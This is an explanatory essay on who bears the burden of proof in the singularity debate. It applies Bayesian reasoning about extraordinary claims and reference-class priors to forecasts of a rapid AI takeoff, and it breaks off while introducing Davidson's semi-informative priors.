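# Burden of proof for claims about the technological singularity, and what skeptics owe in return

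## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what the dispute is about

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow more capable at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human beings and human history changes fundamentally. It relies on an intelligence explosion, in which better AI builds better AI, each round faster than the last. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it counts as rapid if it lasts months or a few years. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about the idea since the 1960s, and much of the argument is about who has to prove what.

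Skeptics, who doubt or deny that there will be a rapid takeoff, tend to say that this is an extraordinary claim and that advocates must provide extraordinary evidence. Advocates, who hold that a rapid takeoff is likely enough to take seriously, often answer that skeptics should do the research to show it is wrong. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the first demand in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), writing that advocates "owe us many excellent reasons" before anyone should give their growth claims much credence. Sumpter (2013), in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, dismissed the topic for lack of data. Häggström (2013) made the second demand in his reply, *No nonsense*, telling his fellow mathematician to "roll up his sleeves" and work on the substance.

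### From Good to Thorstad

The statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that Thorstad starts from. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

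Most of this follows from the definition. A machine that beats every human at everything intellectual also beats every human at machine design. Whether an explosion follows depends on how the gains change over many generations. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and each design takes the same time. Then capability grows without limit. But if the first successor is 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever without becoming more than about 21% better than the first. Good's definition allows both cases, so his "unquestionably" depends on an assumption about later gains that he doesn't state in that passage.

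Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described the process more concretely in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably then reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The result would be an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it. He guessed the date would be 1978. By 1965 he was saying only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Both dates have passed, which counts against Good's forecasts of when the first such machine would arrive but is much weaker evidence about his claim of what happens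 once it exists.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did much to popularize the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. More specifically, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, the greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". "Singularity" here means the point past which, he thought, existing models of the future stop being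 useful.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat Vinge's term as a later name for what Good described. The two ideas are close, but it helps to distinguish the process (the explosion) from the historical break it is supposed to cause, because one can believe that AI will speed up its own improvement for a while and still doubt that the speed-up will go far enough to end the human era.

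Thorstad's version is the most exact of the three. He defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he uses is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, which excludes Vinge's biological route. The growth must last long enough to produce the discontinuity. He cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who take as their minimum a machine at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

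Not every advocate says that an intelligence explosion will happen. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defended the claim that, if human-level AI arrives, there is a "good chance" that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI. That is much easier to support than Good's "unquestionably". Much of the misunderstanding between the two sides comes from skeptics asking for proof that the explosion will happen when the advocate has said only that it might.

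### What "accelerating" means

How bold the hypothesis is depends on the kind of growth it assumes. For example, if a system's intelligence starts at 1 on some scale, the kind of growth affects how long it takes to reach 1,000.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. If the system takes two years to go from 1 to 2, it takes almost 2,000 years to reach 1,000.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, but about twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The faster rate would be astonishing progress by most standards, but it is still too slow for what many advocates have in mind.

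Hyperbolic growth is faster again, because the percentage rate itself goes up as the quantity goes up. In the model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and heads to infinity at 18. A short equation gives almost exactly this curve:

dI/dt = k · I · (1 + I), with k = (ln 2)/18 per month

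Here I is the system's intelligence. The 1 in the bracket can stand for a constant effort by human engineers, and the I beside it for the system's own contribution, which grows as the system does. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7, the third 2.7 and the fourth 1.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into 18 months, so the curve has no finite value at that point. With exponential growth, every doubling would take as long as the first.

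As these cases show, the word "accelerating" is ambiguous. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, adding more units each year than the year before, but its percentage rate stays constant. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both absolute and percentage terms. Chalmers models the explosion as exponential, but according to Thorstad most authors have something faster in mind. Bostrom thinks it highly likely that the takeoff will be either "fast", taking minutes, hours or days, or "moderate", taking months or years.

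No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic model has to fail somewhere. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population growth and implied an infinite population in 2026. Instead growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected a plateau near 11 billion by 2100. Advocates accept that curves flatten. Häggström says that all serious thinkers in the area accept physical limits and that nobody should take the mathematical sense of "singularity" literally. The two sides disagree about whether the flattening will come before or after AI has left human beings far behind. The population case shows that a well-fitted hyperbola can mislead badly, but it doesn't show where the limits on machine intelligence lie.

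All these figures also require a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is coherent and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the predicted growth in machine intelligence.

### Weaker claims that travel with it

Three other claims often stand in for the singularity hypothesis in conversation, and each can be true while the hypothesis is false.

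One claim is that AI will reach human level. Thorstad grants this for the sake of argument and still doubts the singularity hypothesis. A machine as able as a good engineer may improve its successors at an engineer's pace, or somewhat faster, without setting off runaway growth in intelligence.

Another claim is that AI will transform the economy or speed up technology in general. Thorstad sets such economic claims aside as weaker and contentious, though he thinks they deserve serious consideration. A recent example is the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, that AI capable of accelerating research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. This would matter a great deal if true, but it concerns the pace of technology and doesn't imply that any machine will be a thousand times more intelligent than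 a person. A very large number of AI researchers at about the human level might be enough to produce that progress.

The singularity hypothesis requires AI to take over the work of improving AI, and progress to accelerate as a result. AI progress can be fast without meeting either condition, since people might still do most of that work and the percentage rate of improvement might stay constant. Fast progress may well be evidence for the hypothesis, but the strength of that evidence needs a separate argument.

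Good and Vinge both saw that machines could become very useful without becoming superhumanly intelligent. Good allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that there was none. Even below a ceiling, he expected machines to be "fantastically useful" for looking things up. He thought they would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading methods, translate languages, and write rather uninspired music and poetry. Vinge described a future in which hardware gets very powerful and then levels off, because people fail to automate the design work that further progress needs. He wrote that this future would probably look like a golden age, but it would lack superhuman intelligence, which he considered the essence of the Singularity, and would therefore be only a "glut of technical riches".

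The physicist Michael Nielsen offers a way to keep these claims apart with numbers. It uses the idea of a credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits Vinge's story into three events. A is computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence. C is that the world changes beyond recognition as a result. Since C requires B and B requires A, the credences multiply:

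P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could put each of the first two factors anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the last from 0.2 to 0.9. The product then runs from 0.2% to just over 70%. With ranges he considers more moderate, it runs from about 1% to about 50%.

The ranges are weak evidence. They reflect Nielsen's judgement that nobody understands minds or computers well enough to be more confident, and a reader who disagrees will get a different answer. One commenter pointed out that if every step gets a similar range, dividing the story into more steps lowers the overall probability. Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing as long as the smaller steps multiply back to the old figure. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain where the old figure came from. The formula does show which step people disagree about. Someone who puts 0.9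 on human-level AI, 0.1 on rapid self-improvement after that and 0.9 on the last step gets an overall probability of about 8%. That person can consistently be nearly sure of the weak claim and doubtful of the strong one.

### Three things that "burden of proof" can mean

The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim before others are expected to accept it. In the singularity dispute, the phrase covers three questions: how likely the claim is, who must argue for it, and what to do before the dispute is settled. These questions are separate in a criminal trial. A juror may privately think it 70% likely that the defendant is guilty, but the prosecution must still present its case first, and the defence can win without proving anything. Well before the verdict, a judge has to decide whether the defendant waits at home or in a cell. The same evidence bears on all three questions,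 but the rules for answering them differ.

A person deciding what to believe starts from a prior, which is their credence, or degree of belief, in a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. When Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary, he means that its prior is low, so only strong evidence could make it credible. He says low credence is appropriate until someone supplies that evidence. His conclusion applies to a person weighing the evidence alone as much as to one in a debate, and it depends on whether the prior really is low.

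Nick Szabo, who wrote *Beware Pascal's Scams*, objected that coming up with "quasi-plausible catastrophic scenarios" does not put the burden of proof on skeptics. As a rule of discussion this is hard to fault, because otherwise anyone could keep everyone else busy by inventing dangers. But the rule only determines who must argue next, not how likely the claim is. Häggström was therefore consistent when he conceded to Sumpter that the burden was his but still regarded the likelihood of an intelligence explosion as an open problem.

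A third question is what to do while the matter is unsettled, and answering the other two does not answer it. Governments and research funders act before the evidence is complete, so they have to weigh the harm each possible mistake would do. Thorstad discusses one example, the windfall clauses some authors have proposed, under which technology companies would commit to redistributing profits above a certain level. If the hypothesis is correct, he writes, these deserve herculean effort today; if AI progress is slower, they remain important but are less urgent. His low credence in the hypothesis is therefore a reason to do less about windfall clauses, but not to ignore them.

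The skeptic's demand for extraordinary evidence is about what to believe. The advocate's demand for research can mean two things. Sometimes it means that the skeptic has not answered an existing argument and owes a reply. At other times it means that someone should investigate the singularity hypothesis because so much may depend on it, and a skeptic can agree with that while still thinking the hypothesis very unlikely.

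## What it means to demand extraordinary evidence

The skeptic's demand comes from the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Writers on religion used versions of it in the early eighteenth century to decide which reports of miracles to believe. It makes good sense as a rule about probability, but people misuse it when they call a claim extraordinary for reasons that have little to do with its probability.

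### From miracles to the paranormal

*Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) traces the wording to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". Forty years later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known argument for the principle in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He would believe a report of a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the witness to be lying or mistaken than for the event to have happened. He thought no report had ever passed this test.

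Hume was less strict about events that are merely strange. Daniel Loxton's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Skepticblog, 2012) quotes Hume's example of an Indian who has never been anywhere cold and hears that water can freeze solid. The news would surprise him, but it doesn't contradict his experience, because he has never seen water in a cold climate. Hume called such an event extraordinary but not miraculous, and thought it needed "a pretty strong testimony".

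The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the idea in terms of probability in the 1810s. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) describes his example of an urn containing a million balls, only one of which is black. Suppose a witness who is right 99% of the time says that somebody drew the black ball. In a million draws, the black ball comes up about once, but this witness wrongly reports it about 10,000 times. The report is therefore almost certainly false, even though the witness is very reliable.

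In the nineteenth century, Christian writers used the rule against rival believers. One critic of the Quakers demanded in 1824 that their female prophets work miracles. In the twentieth century the rule was used against spirit mediums and psychics. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in 1975 that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". He said a report of two men floating in the air needs more support than a report of two men shaking hands, because floating men would force "a radical reconstruction of our view of nature". By 1977 the astronomer Carl Sagan was saying "evidence" instead of "proof". He used the phrase in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979), and Big Think credits his television series *Cosmos* (1980) with making it popular. Sagan's word is better, as Deming argues, because "proof" suggests a certainty that no empirical science can supply.

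### The rule as arithmetic

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a credence in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A credence of 1 in 1,000, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after counting the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is:

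likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose someone starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 in a rapid takeoff, then learns something that is ten times more probable if a takeoff is coming than if it isn't. Their odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, which is a credence of about 1%. The claim is still very probably false, even though the evidence was quite good. The table shows the results for other priors and strengths of evidence.

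| Prior | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |

This is why Thorstad demands strong evidence. He adds in *Epistemics* (2023) that it isn't enough to show that a claim is physically possible or that current evidence doesn't rule it out.

People often say an observation is "consistent with" their view, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. Clearer Thinking gives the example of Molly, who may or may not be cheating. If she is equally likely to wear a watch either way, her watch is consistent with cheating but is no evidence of it, because the likelihood ratio is 1. This ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The first probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can be high only if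 the second is very small. Evidence for a takeoff is therefore strong only if people would rarely see it when no takeoff is coming.

### When several pieces of evidence share a source

Advocates can reach a likelihood ratio of 1,000 with three independent pieces of evidence that have a ratio of 10 each, instead of a single very strong observation. The ratios multiply, so together the three pieces raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 50%.

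Independence is essential here. Suppose three research groups each announce that a takeoff is coming. Each group is certain to announce a takeoff if one is coming, and has a 10% chance of announcing one if it isn't. If the groups use separate data and separate methods, the chance that all three raise a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. But if all three fitted a curve to the same measurements, an error in those measurements would mislead them all. The chance of three false alarms is then 10%, the same as the chance of one, so the three announcements together have a likelihood ratio of only 10, and the credence stays at about 1%.

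Most real evidence is somewhere in between. If the second and third announcements each double the odds once the first is known, the combined ratio is 40 and the credence is just under 4%.

A dispute about UFOs shows how much it can matter whether reports are independent. The economist Robin Hanson counts over 100,000 reported sightings since 1940, and guesses that at least a thousand are both dramatic and hard to explain. He concludes that some may well involve real and amazing devices. Thorstad replies that witnesses misperceive things and fit what they saw to stories from their culture, as they do with ghosts and Bigfoot. If he is right, the thousand reports share a source of error, and nobody should multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were a thousand separate experiments. Hanson doubts that ordinary mistakes could be so large, but Thorstad objects that Hanson gives no argument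 for this.

In a discussion of Mark Xu's post *Strong evidence is common*, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, made the general point that people become overconfident by using lots of small pieces of information and discounting the correlations between them.

### How the chance of error limits the evidence

Imagine a forecasting method that would predict a takeoff in 20% of cases where none occurs. Even if it never misses a real takeoff, the likelihood ratio of its prediction is at most 1/0.2, or 5. That raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 0.5%, and a prior of 1 in 10 to 36%. Running the method again on the same data doesn't help, since it will repeat the same mistake. The forecaster has to lower the false alarm rate or find a method that fails in different circumstances.

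Marcello Herreshoff gave an everyday example in the discussion of Xu's post. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, then looking at licences, however closely, can never make anyone more than 99.9% sure who they are talking to.

Arguments have error rates too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the figure a reader needs is:

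P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. Almost all of the probability of catastrophe therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

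A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a study that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The mistake may be in the calculation, the model or the background theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

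Long arguments are particularly vulnerable to error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven used around 30 steps to put the risk of a certain disaster below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of failing, which is vastly more than the risk it was meant to measure.

This correction moves both high and low extreme estimates toward the middle. Suppose a skeptic's argument puts the probability of a takeoff at one in a million. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a takeoff would have a 5% probability in that case, the overall probability is about 1 in 2,000. An advocate's argument might put the probability at 99%. If that argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and a takeoff would be only 1% likely in that case, the overall probability falls to about 70%.

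The advocate can't get the 30% just by checking how sound the argument looks, though. Laplace's witness was reliable in general, but he was much more likely to be wrong when he reported the black ball. Similarly, a person who starts out thinking a takeoff very improbable has more reason to suspect a hidden flaw in an argument for one. It is more useful to ask how often people produce equally convincing arguments for forecasts that turn out false. If they do so for 5% of such forecasts, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of at most 20.

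Ord and colleagues recommend adding arguments that don't depend on the first. They praise a safety analysis for CERN's Large Hadron Collider that did this. The analysis argued that any tiny black holes would quickly decay, and that even if they didn't, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### Four meanings of "extraordinary"

Weinberg's *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* says the answer depends on what one means by "extraordinary". Someone who calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary may mean that it has a low prior, conflicts with well-tested theory, is unfamiliar, or would have enormous consequences. Only a low prior and a conflict with theory bear directly on how much evidence the hypothesis needs.

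In Laplace's urn and in the arithmetic above, an "extraordinary" claim is one with a low prior. The lower the prior, the higher the likelihood ratio has to be to reach any given credence. Most of the real disagreement is about what prior a rapid takeoff deserves, which is a separate question.

Conflict with well-tested theory is a very good reason for a low prior. Truzzi had this in mind when he wrote in 1976 of claims that are revolutionary in their implications for established science. The NESS's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007) bases the rule on centuries of accumulated scientific knowledge. A claim to have built a perpetual motion machine conflicts with every experiment that supports the laws of thermodynamics. The singularity hypothesis is different, because no established law of nature forbids a machine that is better than people at designing machines. A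 takeoff is less like a miracle than like ice to Hume's Indian, who had never seen water freeze. That makes the burden of proof lighter, but Hume still wanted strong testimony about the ice.

People often use "extraordinary" to mean unfamiliar. *What is bunk?*, a post for the online rationalist community, calls the likelihood of the Singularity "an extraordinary claim". Its author admits to lacking the background to evaluate it, but finds it implausible and notes that it is outside the academic mainstream. Strangeness is poor evidence against a claim, since many technologies that now exist would once have seemed just as strange. Expert opinion is better evidence, but only if some of the experts have examined the question. As the post points out, if every scientist dismisses an idea because all the others do, their agreement carries no information.

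Some people go further and treat the rule as a duty to defer to the majority. The software developer Hal Finney held that anyone who departs from the majority view needs a high degree of justification. Yudkowsky rejects this and cites his own confident criticism of the Bank of Japan's monetary policy, which he based on economics blogs. Thorstad replies that the example backfires, because growth figures show no obvious change in trend after the bank adopted a new policy. Thorstad seems to be right that Yudkowsky's evidence was thin. But central bankers' opinion counts as evidence because they study monetary policy for a living. It doesn't follow that an opinion deserves the same weight merely because it is common.

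A claim doesn't need more evidence to be credible just because its consequences would be large. Predicting that an asteroid will hit the Earth takes the same quality of data as predicting that it will pass through an equally small region of empty space. But consequences do affect how probable a danger must be before it deserves attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this bar should be lower when the possible disaster is bigger. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It is therefore a mistake to cite a claim's large consequences as a reason to demand more evidence before even investigating it.

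Consequences can still matter indirectly, by making people less reliable. *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?* argues that a surprising claim on a dull topic is usually good evidence, because people rarely bother to make one without a reason. On interesting topics, they may gain from exaggerating or playing down what they know. In the paper's model, a surprising claim from an unreliable speaker is more likely to be unusual noise than unusual truth, and the noise grows exponentially as a report passes along a chain of people. AI is such a topic, and many people have something to gain from talking it up or down, which is a reason to discount both second-hand enthusiasm and second-hand dismissal.

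### Objections to the rule

Deming objects that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which allowed others to use the word against any idea outside the mainstream. For example, two geologists applied it in 2008 to the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago, although there was significant physical evidence for an impact. Truzzi defined the word as "unexpected", but people expect different things.

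Deming would reserve the word "extraordinary" for claims that a massive number of observations contradict. If people have seen a piece of lead fall a million times, he writes, it takes a million and one observations to establish that lead can hang in the air. Earlier observations count against a claim only if they match the new case exactly. Ten million falling stones are no evidence against aeroplanes, because stones don't have engines or wings. If an experiment is new in even one respect, there are no contrary observations, and a single success leaves the evidence at "one-to-zero in favor". By this standard the singularity hypothesis isn't extraordinary, because nobody has seen machines of human ability take over AI research without a singularity following.

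Deming's standard is much too lenient. If a company announced that a new drug cures every kind of cancer, the standard would count nothing against the claim, because nobody has tested that drug before. A sensible doctor would remember how many other promising drugs have failed. Hume, whom Deming credits with the definition, didn't apply it so strictly. He thought a man with no experience of cold countries would need strong testimony to believe in ice, even though nothing in the man's experience contradicted it. Counting observations also ignores where they come from, and a million readings from one faulty instrument may be worth little more than one.

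Deming's complaint that "extraordinary" is vague is fairer. Replacing the word with a prior lets two people say exactly how far apart they are, but it doesn't tell them which prior is right. It also assumes that they can put numbers on their evidence. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* finds no plausible counterpart to the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidential strength for people who can only say that one thing is more likely than another. In the singularity dispute the numbers are rough guesses, useful mainly for showing which guess a conclusion depends on.

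Sean McMahon argues that ordinary evidence is sometimes enough for an extraordinary claim. His example is that every minute you inhale a few of the molecules that Julius Caesar breathed out as he died, which sounds absurd but can be proved with only a textbook and some arithmetic. A breath contains about ten thousand billion billion molecules, and the atmosphere contains about the same number of breaths. So once Caesar's last breath had mixed evenly into the air, every later breath contained about one molecule from it.

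The example shows that a strange claim can be probable, so it doesn't contradict a rule about claims with low priors. Anyone who knows the two numbers should expect the conclusion, and many past measurements support those numbers. McMahon is right that the evidence doesn't have to be new or exotic. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has a similar form, but he only assumed the later gains he needed, whereas chemists have measured the number of molecules in a breath.

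Xu objects that very strong evidence turns up all the time. When he tells a stranger that his name is Mark Xu, the stranger's odds that this is true rise from perhaps 1:1,000,000 to about 20:1, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Looking up a country's capital on Wikipedia has a similar effect. He concludes that "extraordinary evidence might be more common than you think".

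A variation on Laplace's urn helps explain why this works for names. Suppose the million balls have different numbers, and a witness who is right 99% of the time says that somebody drew number 79. A mistaken witness could name any ball that wasn't drawn, so the chance of his wrongly saying 79 is about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is about 99 million, and the report is 99% likely to be true. When the same witness reported the single black ball, the ratio was 99, because every mistake about a white ball produced the same false report. The prior was one in a million in both cases, but an error was much less likely to produce the report of number 79.

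One reader of Xu's post used a similar distinction from the philosopher William MacAskill, between claims that are unlikely and claims that are "fishy". A stranger who says his name is Mark Xu is probably telling the truth, but one who says he is Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, invites suspicion because there are obvious reasons someone might lie about that. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, says his point holds only for questions where the prior is tiny and most sources are honest. Asking ChatGPT whether a complicated technical claim is correct, for instance, gives little evidence either way.

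Hope, fear, commercial interest and a misleading trend can all lead people to the same false prediction of a takeoff, so hearing that prediction is much weaker evidence than it would be if mistaken people made many different predictions.

Xu's point helps an advocate who claims only that a takeoff is likely enough to take seriously. Herreshoff noted that huge likelihood ratios are much more common when they make an improbable idea worth considering than when they make a likely idea nearly certain, and this advocate needs only the first, easier step. But Xu had already cautioned in *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule* that if he is confused enough to be working through the formula explicitly, the evidence probably isn't that strong.

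## How probable a rapid takeoff is before AI-specific evidence is counted

The lower the prior probability of a rapid takeoff, the stronger the evidence for one has to be. People usually set a prior by picking a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and checking how often the event happened in those cases. This works well for house fires, because insurers have records of millions of similar houses. Nobody has a record of takeoffs, so people compare a takeoff with other centuries, other research projects, other periods of economic growth, or earlier predictions about AI. The resulting priors range from about one in a hundred million to more than one in ten.

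Holden Karnofsky goes through most of these comparisons in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He was defending the claim that "transformative AI", meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, will probably arrive this century. He noticed that people often reject such claims as "too wild" without finding a flaw in the argument. He thinks they do this because some simple way of looking at the claim makes it seem very improbable. For example, a founder may have an excellent pitch for why her startup will be the next Google, but there are perhaps millions of startups and nearly all of them end up nothing like Google.

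### Other centuries

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2100 at about two-thirds. If it arrived, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years. Multiplying these gives about a one-third chance that humans stop being the main force and a one-sixth chance that their successor could create such a civilisation. He rounded these to a 15–30% chance that this is the "most important century", depending on which of the two outcomes the phrase refers to.

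Only one century can be the most important. Depending on what counts as human, people have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the prior probability that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, which Karnofsky takes seriously, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, makes a similar argument by counting people. He measures people's influence by how much good they can expect to do by spending resources directly, and considers the claim that we are among the million most influential people ever. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in a hundred million. Raising that to a credence of 1 in 10 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A randomised trial that only just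 reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3. MacAskill doesn't see how informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics have examined, could be so much stronger as evidence.

MacAskill adds that anyone who reaches this conclusion should suspect their own reasoning. If a dealer turns over a pack of cards in perfect order, the pack is much more likely to have been left unshuffled than to have been shuffled fairly into that order. People also find the events around them more vivid than distant ones. His example is Li Si, a philosopher of ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

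MacAskill thinks his argument counts against one well-known story about AI. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the first superintelligent machine might determine how the entire future goes. Anyone who believes this and expects the machine soon must also believe that people alive now are extraordinarily influential, so someone who can't accept that conclusion has to give up one of those two beliefs. This reasoning is valid, but it only affects versions of the singularity hypothesis on which nothing later matters as much. A takeoff could change human history fundamentally and still be followed by larger changes in later centuries. Someone who predicts a takeoff therefore doesn't have to show that it would be the most important event of all time, just as nobody has to show this about the industrial revolution to believe that it happened.

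Karnofsky's main reply is that this century is not a random draw, because if humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the very earliest humans. MacAskill points out that being early means little by itself, since the first person has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person. It matters only if decisive events tend to come early, and Karnofsky thinks at least one of them will. He finds it reasonable to expect that humanity will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to put a 10% chance on its doing so within the next 100 centuries. Either way, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 per century.

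MacAskill's concessions lead to a similar figure. He accepts that the present is very unusual because the economy is growing so fast. Even 2% annual growth, sustained for 10,000 years, would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth can only occupy a small part of a long history. He says that if you see even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, you should see at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spreading that 10% evenly over a hundred centuries again gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most influential.

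From a prior of 1 in 1,000, reaching Karnofsky's 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 180, and reaching his 30% takes about 430. He accepts that this leaves him with a burden of proof. The burden is heavy, but two or three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each would roughly meet it. From a prior of 1 in 10 million, he would need ratios of about 1.8 million and 4.3 million. If he compared this century only with the nine that follow it, his prior would be 1 in 10 and he would need ratios of only about 1.6 and 3.9.

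In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises the way MacAskill sets up the question. MacAskill builds a vast future population into the claim he is testing, whereas many people who call our time uniquely important do so because they fear there may be no such future. If the number of remaining centuries, N, is uncertain, the prior probability that this century is the most influential of them is the average of 1/N over the possible futures, E(1/N), and not 1 divided by the average of N, 1/E(N). Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of ten million. The prior is then slightly over 10%, because in the short future there are no other centuries. Dividing by the average number of centuries would wrongly give about one in nine million.

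Mogensen assumes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and gets a prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the lowest one MacAskill mentions, which is one in a million trillion. He is right about the mathematics, but the correction does little to make a rapid takeoff more probable. The extra probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon, from any cause, and people in those futures are the most influential left because nobody comes after them.

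MacAskill has since changed his mind somewhat. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours titled a section of an interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history", and he co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. This change doesn't refute his earlier calculation of the prior, which left out any evidence about AI.

### Other research projects

A takeoff requires AI of roughly human ability, and one can estimate how probable such AI is from how long people have been trying to build it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation when the field of AI began in 1956. Every year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human,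 at no greater cost. He asks what probability the person should have given, at the end of 2020, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

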